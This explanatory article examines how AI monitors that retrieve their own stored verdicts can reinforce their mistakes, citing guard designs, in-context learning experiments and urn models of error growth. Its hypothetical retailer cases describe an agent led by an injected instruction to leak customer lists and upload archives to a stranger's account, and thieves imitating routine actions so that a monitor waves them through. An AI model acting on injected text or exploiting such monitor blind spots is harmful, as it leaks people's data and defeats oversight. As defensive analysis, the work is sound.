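# Self-reinforcing error in AI monitors that retrieve their own past decisions

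## How a monitor comes to learn from its own verdicts

An AI monitor is a model that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system and gives a verdict on each one, such as allow, warn or block. Papers also call monitors guards, guardrails or judges. Developers use them to check agents (AI systems that act through tools, for instance by running commands or sending email) because nobody can read everything an agent does. Some monitors have a memory, which is a searchable store of past cases and verdicts kept outside the model's weights. For each new case, the system looks up similar old ones and shows them to the model as examples. If the stored verdicts are the monitor's own, this can cause self-reinforcing error, in which a mistaken verdict is retrieved as an example and leads the model to make another mistake, which is then stored too.

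A monitor can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or miss something harmful, and the rates of these two errors can differ widely. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for deep research agents, which plan an investigation, search the web and write up the results. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the research model, the guard's check on the finished report raised no false alarms but missed 61% of what it should have caught. Its check on research plans had the opposite imbalance when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the plans, flagging 58% of the sound ones and missing 15% of the faulty ones. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but a memory of verdicts will have the same imbalance as the monitor that produced them.

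Many recent monitors are general-purpose language models that work from a prompt containing the policy, a description of the case and a request for a verdict. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, each a case with its verdict, can change the model's verdicts without changing its weights. A fixed handful of examples suits a narrow task, but a monitor that handles thousands of kinds of action needs different examples for different cases, and so needs a way to find them.

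That is the job of retrieval. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the toy lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it comes to 24/25, or 0.96. The judge that Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, describe uses lists of 512 numbers and takes the three stored cases with the highest similarity, a procedure known as nearest-neighbour retrieval. High similarity means that two descriptions resemble each other, which is not the same as deserving the same verdict. An order to delete a test database and an order to delete the live one may differ by a single word. Such pairs, alike on the surface and opposite in their correct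 verdicts, are surface twins.

### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer uses an agent for office work, and a monitor reads every email before it is sent. The agent is about to send a spreadsheet with the names and addresses of 4,000 customers to an outside recipient. The system embeds a description of this action and searches the memory. It finds three close precedents, which are stored cases with their verdicts. Two are customer lists sent to the firm's delivery contractor, and one is a supplier list sent to its accountant. All three carry the verdict "allow", which was correct in each case.

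This time, the agent is about to email the list to an address from a message that reached its inbox that morning with a polite request for the list. The recipient is not a contractor. The monitor's prompt contains the whole thread and three examples of business data leaving the company without trouble. The monitor answers "allow", with the rationale that the firm routinely shares such lists with logistics partners. The email goes out, and the system stores the case, the verdict and the rationale as a fourth precedent.

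The wrong verdict enters the memory at that last step. Until then, the company has suffered one miss and one leak. Afterwards, the next request of this kind has a closer match in memory than the delivery contractor case, and that match is a mistake, stored in the same format as the sound precedents around it with nothing to mark it as wrong.

The precedents may not have caused the mistake, since the monitor might have passed the email with an empty memory too. Its own-reading error is how often it would be wrong on a kind of case without seeing any precedents. This error can be scattered, say one in fifty such emails, in which case most of the precedents similar to any new email are still correct. It can also be systematic, meaning that the monitor gets most cases of the kind wrong, so its precedents agree with each other and look like settled practice.

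### Why designers store verdicts anyway

One reason to let a monitor retrieve its past verdicts is consistency. A language model can give different verdicts on two nearly identical cases, which is hard to explain to the person who received the stricter one. Huang and colleagues instruct their guard to use its memory to "remain consistent with prior decisions" and to include the memory's influence in its reasoning. The instruction makes no exception for wrong decisions, so a guard that follows it will repeat its earlier mistakes in similar cases.

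Stored verdicts also save money. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system for vetting agents' actions. An earlier version of that system cached its verdicts so that it did not pay twice to judge an identical context. Human labels can be a larger expense. Three experts reviewed the 956 examples in the Workerville judge's memories, whereas a monitor's own verdicts cost nothing extra and accumulate as it runs.

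Retrieving past decisions also lets the monitor adapt faster than retraining would. If the retailer hires a new delivery firm on Monday morning, one stored case can change that afternoon's verdicts, while retraining would require a labelled dataset, a training run and a round of tests. A bad precedent takes effect just as quickly as a good one.

### The step that goes missing

The practice of solving new problems from stored cases is much older than language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps:

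1. Retrieve the most similar case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution to the new problem.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who examines a patient, recalls another with similar symptoms from two weeks earlier, and starts from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. The revise step then checks the solution against evidence from outside the physician's memory. Either somebody applies the solution and sees what happens, or a teacher evaluates it. Aamodt and Plaza note that this usually takes place outside the case-based system and can be slow, since a medical treatment may take hours or months to succeed or fail. The system may store the case in the meantime, but must mark it as "non-evaluated". A simulation can sometimes replace the real-world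 test. CHEF, an early program that devised cooking recipes, tried each recipe on an internal model of cooking and used the model's account of any failure to repair the recipe.

The retailer's monitor has three of the four steps. Its search is the retrieve step and its filing is the retain step. Judging with precedents in view is a looser form of reuse than the one Aamodt and Plaza describe for simple classification, where the new case takes the class of the old one. A language model also reads the new case and can depart from the precedents. The monitor has no revise step, and it files each verdict without testing it or marking it as untested.

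Carelessness can leave a monitor's verdicts unchecked, but so can a lack of evidence about whether they were right. Blocking an action removes the evidence of what it would have done. When a monitor allows a harmful action, the harm may never come to light, or may surface too late for anyone to connect it with the verdict. Complaints provide some of the missing feedback. An employee whose legitimate email was blocked has reason to complain, while customers whose addresses leaked do not know there was a verdict. Feedback from ordinary use is therefore more likely to correct stored false alarms than stored misses.

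### Whose labels are in the memory

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sorts the memories of agentic judges, which are evaluators that gather evidence or run targeted checks before they decide, into three kinds by content. Process memory holds the running notes of a single evaluation. Artifact memory holds items from the case at hand, such as document pages or analysis reports, that later steps reopen. Experience memory carries material from earlier evaluations, such as failure cases or critique templates, over to new ones. The survey also sorts memories by how the judge reads them (whole, condensed, or by selective retrieval) and by what triggers an update (each step, a shortage of space, or an outcome worth keeping). In these terms, a store of precedents is experience memory read by selective retrieval.

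This scheme leaves out who supplied the labels, which determines whether a monitor can learn from its own mistaken verdicts, but it does indicate how common the risk is. You et al. found that most agentic judges keep only a short buffer within one run and that few reuse experience across cases, so the loop for now threatens only a minority of designs, at least among evaluators. Guards on live traffic may differ.

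People labelled the examples in the Workerville judge's memory. Workerville is a benchmark that puts agents in simulated workplaces and looks for unauthorised disclosure, destructive operations, and work that falls short while the agent appears to comply. Luo and colleagues built a separate memory for each type of failure, with 241, 238 and 477 examples respectively. They clustered recorded episodes by embedding, aiming for about one cluster per ten episodes, and took the most central episode from each cluster. Three experts independently labelled every selected episode, wrote down the evidence and a rationale, and settled disagreements by discussion. The memories include only cases that passed this review.

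On held-out sets of 200 episodes for each kind of misconduct, half safe and half unsafe, the judge agreed with a separate group of experts 98.0%, 97.5% and 95.0% of the time. All the models in that comparison had the same memories, so the figures do not isolate what the examples contribute. The judge reads from the memory but does not add its verdicts to it, which matters more for the feedback loop than the judge's accuracy. An expert's mistake in the memory could still mislead the judge, perhaps many times, but the number of wrong entries would stay the same.

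Other designs write to memory during use but take the label from outside the monitor. *LiSA* (2026) uses reported mistakes with corrected labels. In *Membrane* (2026), a model that plans memory updates receives an "oracle verdict", produced by comparing the guard's decision with the known role of the query. This model can delete an entry that misled the guard. Both designs restore a version of the revise step, as long as a person or some other source can supply the right answer.

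*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that stores safety checks instead of verdicts. A check is something to verify before an action goes ahead, such as whether moving a file would overwrite another one. The system files its checks under the agent's action, described both in plain language and as a command. Two copies of the same language model maintain the checks. The Analyzer retrieves the checks for similar actions and revises, merges or adds to them. The Executor then works through the list, deletes checks that seem redundant, incorrect or too strict, and saves the result to memory. The stated goal is to approach the ideal set of checks for each action, but nobody can observe that set, so the model that wrote the checks also decides which of them are wrong.

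AGrail's tools keep it from being a closed loop, because the Executor can query the file system or a table of permissions for facts that no language model generated. In tests on an operating system, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the guard allowed 96% of harmless actions and blocked every prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads). A bad check could still do more damage than a bad verdict, because a check is a rule that applies to every similar action until the Executor deletes it.

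Huang and colleagues' deep-research guard comes closest to the simplest form of the loop, in which a monitor's own verdicts become its precedents. After each check, the guard stores its label, confidence and rationale in long-term memory, along with a severity score from 0 for safe content to 3 for content it must refuse. At the next check of the same type, it compares the new text with every stored text, selects the closest few above a similarity threshold, and adds their labels, confidences and similarity scores to the prompt. Across five research models, the full system raised the rate of successful defence by an average of 16.5 percentage points and kept refusals of harmless requests at about 6%. The ablation adds guards one stage at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the memory. *AgentTrust* also stores its judge's verdicts, but warns that errors compound if all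 of them are stored.

If the guard's confidence falls below a threshold, the system sends the verdict to a person, who accepts or changes it. The threshold is 0.5 by default, and the guard's prompt defines 0.5 to 0.6 as moderate confidence, so a moderately confident verdict can enter the memory without human review. If a retrieved precedent has a severity of 2 or more, the threshold rises to 0.7. Other signs of risk, such as a recent human override, raise it to 0.8.

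Under this rule, a stored false alarm with a high severity makes human review of similar cases more likely, but a stored miss has a severity of 0 and leaves the threshold unchanged. Yet at the first stage, where the guard checks the user's request, the miss rate was much higher than the false alarm rate (33% to 45% across the five research models, against 8% to 10%). A person who is asked to review a case can also request similar past cases for guidance, but those come from the same memory.

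## How a retrieved verdict sways the next one

A stored mistake affects a new case only if the search retrieves it and the model then follows it. The search returns only precedents similar to the new case, so a memory that is accurate on average can still mislead the model on some kinds of cases.

Suppose a monitor has stored 10,000 verdicts and 200 of them are wrong, an error rate of 2%. The system retrieves three precedents at a time. If a share e of the candidates is wrong, and the three are independent draws, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

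3e² − 2e³.

At e = 0.02, this happens about once in 850 cases. Now suppose that 150 of the 200 mistakes concern uploads to outside storage, and that the memory holds only 250 such uploads. For a new upload, e is 0.6 and the chance of this happening is 65%. The average error rate across the memory is still 2%, so anyone who checked a random sample would think the memory was reliable.

Real mistakes do bunch together like this. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 solve 600 arithmetic word problems without examples in the prompt. It got 128 (21.3%) wrong. When they sorted the problems into eight clusters by embedding, the error rate in the worst cluster was 52.3%. They suggest that the model lacked some skill those problems needed, which makes this a systematic error. If the model's answers were stored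 in a memory, most of those from that cluster would be wrong.

### Surface twins

Every night, the furniture retailer's agent compresses the day's order records and uploads them to a storage folder in the firm's cloud account. The monitor has correctly allowed this hundreds of times. One night, the agent reads a web page containing an instruction to send the same archive to a folder with a nearly identical name in a stranger's account. The command, file and time are all as usual, so the theft looks like the routine upload on the surface, and the search will return a page of routine uploads marked "allow".

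A crude similarity measure that records only which words occur shows why. Two twenty-word descriptions that differ in a single word have a cosine similarity of 19/20, or 0.95. An earlier theft described in mostly different words, with eight of the twenty in common, scores 0.40. Embedding models recognise paraphrases and would rate the earlier theft as more similar than that. But a general-purpose embedding model has no information about the firm's policy, so nothing makes it give the owner of the folder more weight than everything else in the description.

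Each routine upload in this example deserved its "allow", so removing every error from the memory would not help. A theft that the monitor rightly blocked can also lead it to block the next honest upload. The monitor is likely to retrieve the most misleading precedents for the hardest cases, because thieves have good reason to imitate routine actions, which fill the memory with "allow" verdicts.

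A similar problem occurs in mathematics. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a geometry question whose closest worked example, as measured by embedding, needed a different method. The model reused that example's steps and got the question wrong, while a less similar example with the right structure helped. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in worked examples while keeping every answer correct. They found that accuracy could still fall substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks.

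### Early experiments on copied labels

Researchers have disagreed about how much a model follows the labels on its examples. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label more. Reordering one set of four examples changed its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured whichever label was more common in the prompt, and favoured the last label even more. After three positive examples and then one negative, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

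Zhao and colleagues also exposed the bias by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" and "negative" a probability of 50% each, but after one negative example followed by one positive, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. An operator could test a monitor the same way, by giving it an empty case with the precedents it has just retrieved.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, seemed to find the opposite. They tested six language models, each with two ways of scoring the possible answers, on 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels in each prompt's 16 examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The examples still helped, apparently by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and what format to use. One model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification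 when every label was wrong.

This result offers limited reassurance about a monitor, because Min and colleagues drew their examples at random from each dataset. Few of those examples would have closely resembled the case in question, and their random labels contradicted each other. A monitor that retrieves its own past decisions is given close matches, and if it has made a systematic error, the wrong labels on those matches agree.

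Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave models examples whose labels were consistently wrong. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below random guessing. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions of it trained to follow instructions never dropped clearly below guessing, so instruction training gave some protection. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and again the larger ones were easier to mislead, with or without instruction training. Precedents are useful because a model can learn a new rule from a few examples, but it can learn a bad rule from them just as well.

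The experiment closest to a memory of unchecked verdicts is also from Zhang and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 eight worked examples for each problem, with solutions it had generated itself. It scored 82.8% when the examples were the eight most similar problems, 86.2% when they were eight random ones, and 78.7% with no examples. The gap between similar and random examples was much wider on the 128 problems that GPT-3 had got wrong without examples. It got 46.9% of these wrong again with similar examples, and 25.8% with random ones.

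Together, the figures imply that on problems the model had solved unaided, it made about 43 new mistakes with similar examples and about 50 with random ones. The similar examples were therefore no worse in general, but they produced lower accuracy overall because they led the model to repeat its old mistakes. In one problem, a chef has cooked some of his potatoes and the question is how long the rest will take. GPT-3 had answered near-identical questions with the time for all the potatoes, and it made the same mistake again when shown those answers.

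Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity", and the effect depends on who solved the examples. On two other datasets that came with human-written solutions, similar examples did better than random ones (48.0% against 47.6%, and 39.7% against 36.2%). Similarity can also help when a model improves its own examples before using them, as in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024).

Their remedy, Auto-CoT, takes one example from each cluster, so that a single cluster full of wrong answers can't fill the prompt. Its accuracy did not fall significantly even when half the examples were wrong. Another version added its own unchecked answers to the pool after each batch of 30 questions. From the second batch on, it did about as well as hand-written examples, so storing unchecked answers did not set off a spiral of errors in that test. But a monitor that chose its precedents for variety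 would lose much of the consistency that precedents are meant to provide.

### Wrong precedents and current models

All of those models are obsolete, but newer ones copy too. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Across eight tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were all wrong. On sentiment, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. The model did not fully adopt the reversed rule, but a similar drop could still reduce a monitor to guessing.

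The effect is strongest when all the examples have the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six small models by showing them eight examples with the same label, then an item that needed the other label. Every model's accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were the same and 0% when all eight were. Placing one example with the right label last raised accuracy to 100%, but placing it first had no effect. Liu also traced the computation inside a Llama model and found that the middle layers had the right answer before later layers overrode it.

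These were base models with no instruction training and at most 8 billion parameters. In one instruction-trained model, the usual chat format cut the loss to 18 points. Even so, the result is a concern for nearest-neighbour retrieval, which tends to return precedents that agree.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters copy labels from the examples in their prompts. At each example's label, the model records the class of the sentence before it. When it reaches the new sentence, it finds the examples whose class matches and copies their labels. Other components make the model less likely to repeat the most recent label, and disabling them leaves it biased towards that label.

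Gao and Gao also replaced the sentence in one of six examples but kept that example's label. A sentence of the opposite class made the right answer about eighteen times less likely relative to the wrong one. A different sentence of the same class changed that ratio by only about 8%. Their tasks were simple, such as telling praise from complaint. But if a monitor's lookup works the same way, the outcome for surface twins depends on whether the model has already put the theft and the routine upload in the same class. If it has, the precedent's other details will hardly matter.

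The most direct evidence on current models comes from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested decisions on refunds and insurance claims. The researchers gave a model a written policy, a request and three past cases that differed from the request in only a few details. They picked close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. They switched the three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" and changed nothing else. On paraphrases of nine real policies, approvals rose by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On invented policies, they rose by 53.7 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

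None of these models is its developer's strongest, but a monitor that has to read every action may not be either. Letting DeepSeek think before answering reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5. The effect also appeared on requests that the model otherwise answered consistently. Luna gave the same answer all six times on 45 of the requests when it saw no precedents, and the recorded decisions still moved its answers to those requests by 27.2 points.

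The effect was 42.7 points when the three past cases were near-copies of the request itself, but only 9 points when they were near-copies of another request under the same policy. Copying is therefore strongest with the closely matching cases that a good similarity search finds.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect from the decisions attached to them. With the decisions hidden, DeepSeek approved a request 26.2 percentage points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak by comparison. As a result, wrong precedents pushed DeepSeek harder toward their own decision than correct ones did. It approved 55.1% of requests with no precedents. The rate fell to 44.1% beside three correct approvals, because the facts more than cancelled the effect of the decisions, and rose to 73.6% beside three wrong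 approvals, because both pushed toward approval. Three correct denials lowered the rate to 28.7%, and three wrong ones lowered it to 5.6%.

A stored miss would put a monitor in the same position as those wrong approvals did. The new harmful action looks no worse than the old one, which the monitor approved. With surface twins, comparing the new action to the stored one might help the monitor if the stored description includes the fact that made the routine upload acceptable.

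Yao and colleagues also measured what happens when the wrong precedents resemble the new case. They built a store of past cases, flipped a quarter of the decisions and let a keyword search choose three precedents for each request. Random flips moved DeepSeek's decisions 18.3 points toward the false labels. When they flipped the same number among the cases the search ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points.

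### When memory makes an agent fail

Agents that keep lessons from past tasks face a similar problem, and Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined how it arises. They ran an agent on household, science, crafting, retail and app tasks, with and without several kinds of memory. They collected 355 failures with memory on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they differed and assigned a cause.

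| Cause of the failure | Cases | Equivalent in a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | A mistaken verdict in memory |
| A sound lesson, used outside its scope | 41 | A surface twin |
| A sound lesson, misread or stretched | 45 | A precedent that displaces a condition in the policy |
| A better lesson was available | 28 | A more relevant precedent that the search missed or the monitor ignored |
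| No link to memory | 171 | Ordinary variation between runs |

The first three causes apply directly to monitors, and wrong lessons may cause even more of the errors there. The agent's memory started from a true record of which tasks had succeeded, and the errors came from guessing why. A monitor often has no such record. The fourth cause applies in a different form. Some of these agents had every lesson in the prompt and followed the wrong one, while a monitor with three precedents may never see the one it needed.

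The last row is nearly half the total, which is a reason not to blame memory for every failure that follows its use. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it usually solved. With a plain list of lessons, it failed 6.5% of those tasks and its average score rose from 79.5 to 87.0, so the harm was real but smaller than the benefit. A model identified the causes by reading the agent's reasoning, which may not reveal what drove a decision.

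### Whether reasons and evidence weaken copying

A stored rationale could show the monitor why an old verdict doesn't apply to a new case, but it also gives the monitor more to copy. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that when a worked example shares a lot of wording with a new question, reasoning models often treat the two as equivalent and copy the example's intermediate steps and even its conclusion.

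Zhang and colleagues found that a rationale strongly influences a model even when it belongs to a different problem. GPT-3 scored 91.7% with hand-written examples. When they shuffled the questions, leaving each rationale paired with its own answer, it scored 73.8%. Shuffling the rationales instead lowered the score to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers lowered it to 17.0%. The model was far more sensitive to a mismatch between rationale and answer than to one between rationale and question. A monitor's rationale for a wrong verdict will usually match the verdict but not the case, as in the shuffled-question examples.

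Some rationales add no new information. In one refund decision that Yao and colleagues describe, DeepSeek justified its approval partly by citing "similar past cases", whose labels were false. If a system stored that rationale, the next reader would see the old error repeated as an explanation.

Giving the agent the evidence behind each lesson seems to work better. Lee and colleagues linked each lesson to the full record of the run it came from, and told the agent to consult the record when a lesson was vague, came from a failed run or conflicted with another. Failures on tasks the agent usually solved fell from 6.5% to 4.5%, and the average score rose by a further 3.2 points, but each task cost 17% more. Wrong and out-of-scope lessons caused 13 failures instead of 26. In the text-based games, the agent revised a lesson in about a quarter of the runs where it opened a record.

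For the retailer, the equivalent would be keeping the whole email thread or the full upload command with each verdict. The monitor could then see that the earlier archive went to the firm's own account. This would help with cases that are only superficially alike and verdicts based on a misreading. It would help less when the monitor missed a harmful action that looked innocent at the time, because the record contains only what the monitor saw then.

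If the store includes the facts of each case, a model can also judge an old case again before the monitor sees it. Yao and colleagues used a second model call to re-decide each retrieved case without seeing its recorded decision. With a quarter of the stored labels flipped, this cut the shift caused by the false labels from 18.3 or 40.2 points to less than 10. But the re-deciding model also made mistakes. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those mistakes too, the improvement was 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal. Hiding the old decisions worked about as well against random flips but less well against flips in the top-ranked cases, where 16.7 points of the shift remained. Re-deciding is likely to work better on flipped labels than on a monitor's own systematic errors, since a model that misread a case the first time will probably misread it again.

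## When errors grow and when they fade: a simple model

The experiments so far measured how precedents shift a single decision, but a monitor makes thousands of decisions, and each becomes a precedent for later ones. A simple model illustrates where that can lead. Nobody has fitted it to a working monitor, and its inputs are round numbers chosen to make the behaviour easy to see.

Take one kind of case, such as uploads to outside storage. Let m be the share of stored precedents of that kind that are wrong, and b the monitor's own-reading error. Let w be the weight that precedents carry. With probability w the monitor follows them, and otherwise it judges the case as if the memory were empty. Finally, let g(m) be the chance that the retrieved precedents favour the wrong verdict. The next stored verdict is then wrong with probability

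(1 − w)b + w g(m).

If this is higher than m, the share of wrong precedents tends to rise, and if it is lower, the share tends to fall. The share settles where the two are equal. It changes more slowly as the memory grows, since one new entry among 10,000 affects it far less than one among ten. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews the mathematics of such processes, and one of its examples is a growing memory of correct and erroneous items.

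### Copying one precedent

Suppose the system retrieves a single precedent, drawn at random from those of the right kind. Then g(m) = m, and for any w below 1 the memory settles at m = b. Copying alone therefore does not raise the average error. The monitor repeats some mistakes it would not have made on its own, but it also repeats correct verdicts on cases it would otherwise have got wrong.

If w is 1, the monitor only copies, and the process is known as Pólya's urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls always settles at some value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). The early draws affect that value most. If the first ball is red, the urn becomes two-thirds red,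 while the thousandth draw hardly changes the mix. Similarly, two identical monitors that only copied could end up with very different error rates because of their first few verdicts.

Even a little independent judgment removes this effect in the long run. In a variant called Friedman's urn, each draw might add 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour, which corresponds to w = 0.998 and b = 0.5. The urn still always ends up half red and half black.

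However, m can approach its resting point very slowly. By Franchini's formula for this case, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−w), where n is the number of precedents. At w = 0.85, the memory must grow a hundredfold to halve that distance. Suppose a monitor with an own-reading error of 10% starts with ten precedents, five of them wrong. By the time it has 1,000, about 30% of them will still be wrong on average. Halving the distance in Friedman's urn would require growth by a factor on the order of 10^150.

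This kind of straight-line feedback can still ruin a memory if the system has to store something even when it has no good candidate. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied detectors that look for inputs unlike their training data and keep a memory of apparent anomalies. They store a fixed fraction of every batch, choosing the items that look most anomalous. If a batch contains no anomalies, everything they store from it is wrong, so the own-reading error is 100%.

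Across 96 combinations of data and detector, the chance that a new entry was wrong rose almost linearly with the share of entries already wrong, with a slope of about 0.95. When anomalies were rare and came in bursts, ordinary data ended up making up more than 90% of the "anomaly" memory. Another version compared candidates only with a fixed reference set instead of the memory, so w was effectively 0, and the wrong share never exceeded 11.1%.

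### Following the majority of three

Now suppose the system retrieves three precedents at random and the monitor follows the majority. The chance that the majority is wrong is g(m) = 3m² − 2m³, the same expression as for the outside uploads earlier. Following the majority amplifies whichever kind of precedent is more common, right or wrong. If 30% of the precedents are wrong, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, and if 70% are wrong, it is wrong 78.4% of the time.

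With w = 0.85 and b = 0.3, if 30% of the precedents in memory are wrong at the start, the next verdict is wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0.216, or 22.9%. This is below 30%, so the memory improves until only about 5% of its precedents are wrong. With the same w, b = 0.7 and a memory that starts 70% wrong, the next verdict is wrong 77.1% of the time, and the memory gets worse until about 95% of its precedents are wrong. A memory of 100 precedents would have to grow to about 3,000 before the share that is wrong fell from 30% to 10% in the first case, or rose from 70% to 90% in the second.

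The table gives the share of wrong precedents once a memory settles, if it starts at the monitor's own-reading error.

| Own-reading error | Settles at, w = 0.5 | Settles at, w = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% or 90%, by chance |
| 70% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

Retrieving past decisions corrects scattered errors but reinforces systematic ones, so overall accuracy can rise while one category gets worse. Suppose 90% of a monitor's cases are of a kind with b = 0.3 and 10% are of a kind with b = 0.7. Without precedents, the monitor is wrong 34% of the time. With w = 0.85 and a settled memory, it is wrong 14% of the time. Judged by the total alone, the memory looks like a success, but the monitor now gets almost every case in the smaller category wrong.

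A weight of 0.85 is probably too high for many monitors. Switching all three precedents in this model shifts decisions by w, so the shifts of 31 to 54 percentage points that Yao and colleagues measured imply weights of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. They measured those shifts on close calls, where precedents should matter most. The middle column is a better guide to such cases, and errors there move in the same directions but less far.

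### Two places to settle

At w = 0.85, a monitor with b = 0.3 has a second, much worse resting point. If more than about 62% of its precedents start out wrong, that share moves to about 83% and stays there. When 70% are wrong, for example, the next verdict has a 71.1% chance of being wrong, so the memory gets worse even though the monitor would be right on most of these cases without it.

A policy change could put a memory in that position. Suppose the furniture retailer decides that its delivery contractor may no longer receive customer lists. Every stored "allow" for such an email is now a wrong precedent. The monitor reads the new policy and would apply it correctly 70% of the time if its memory were empty. But because it also retrieves the old precedents, the share of precedents that are wrong falls from 100% to 83% and then stops falling.

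A memory that starts mostly right can stay that way just as long. With b = 0.7, one that starts less than about 38% wrong settles at 17% wrong. So precedents labelled by experts could keep a monitor mostly right even on cases it misreads, as long as the weight is high enough.

For b = 0.3, the second resting point exists only if w exceeds about 0.83. Below that, the memory recovers from any starting state. But the threshold depends on how many precedents the monitor consults, as an older model of voting shows.

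In *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, Hisakado and Mori (2011) modeled a mix of independent voters, who usually choose the right candidate, and herders, who follow the majority of the last r votes. Their approximation gives the same equation as ours, with the share of herders in place of w. Herders who see one or two votes do exactly as well as the independents. When they see three or more, the electorate can settle into a state where most voters are right or one where most are wrong. If herders see every earlier vote and independents are right 70% of the time, the mostly wrong state becomes possible once herders make up 29% of voters.

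Retrieving more precedents therefore makes scattered errors easier to outvote, but it also lets a false majority survive when the monitor gives precedents less weight. If a monitor followed the majority of a large retrieved set, the weights implied by Yao and colleagues' results could be enough to sustain a false majority. Hisakado and Mori warn that their approximation wrongly treats the visible votes as independent, so its exact thresholds are unreliable when those votes are recent. Drawing precedents at random from the whole memory avoids that particular problem.

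Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed the same split with language models in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented a company with a made-up figure and created a store of ten records about it, nine of which gave the figure with one digit wrong. Then, 150 times in a row, a model read eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. Across 220 runs with five models, 173 stores ended up mostly false and 39 largely recovered. Only eight finished between those groups, about a sixth of the number expected if the results were spread evenly.

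The researchers also measured how often each model gave a false figure for each possible number of false records among the eight, which is the real counterpart of the formula above. They then replaced each model with a weighted coin whose bias followed the measured curve. In the first 15 runs, three for each model, the coins' prediction of how many of a model's stores would end up mostly false was off by at most one. Coins with a fixed bias often finished in the middle instead. The two outcomes therefore come from copying that becomes more likely as the model sees more false records.

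When the experiment used real facts, the models repeated falsehoods less often about the more familiar ones. Shown only false records, they repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar third of the facts and 41% for the most familiar third. A monitor probably also relies more on precedents when it has little else to go on, for example when the policy mentions one of the retailer's internal rules only vaguely.

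### Correcting some verdicts before storage

Suppose a reviewer checks a random share a of new verdicts before the system stores them, and corrects every mistake among them. The next stored verdict is then wrong with probability

(1 − a)[(1 − w)b + w g(m)].

With b = 0.7 and w = 0.85, correcting 5% of verdicts leaves the memory 87% wrong, and correcting 8% leaves it 79% wrong. Correcting more than about 9.3% removes the bad resting point, and the only one left is at about 13% wrong.

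Balachandran proves that sudden jumps like this occur when the feedback is S-shaped and steep enough, as a majority vote is at high weights. The jump doesn't reverse at the same point. If the reviewer in this example stopped altogether after the memory had recovered, the wrong share would rise only to 17%, because it would already be below the 38% line.

Getting there is much harder than one would expect from the 9.3% figure, because the old mistakes stay in the memory and new entries only dilute them. Even if every new verdict were right, a memory that was 95% wrong would have to double in size before the wrong share fell below half. With a reviewer correcting 20% of new verdicts, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold. At 10%, just past the threshold, it would have to grow more than a trillionfold, because the wrong share falls extremely slowly near the point where the bad state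 used to be. A reviewer who starts late would do better to remove old entries as well as correct new verdicts.

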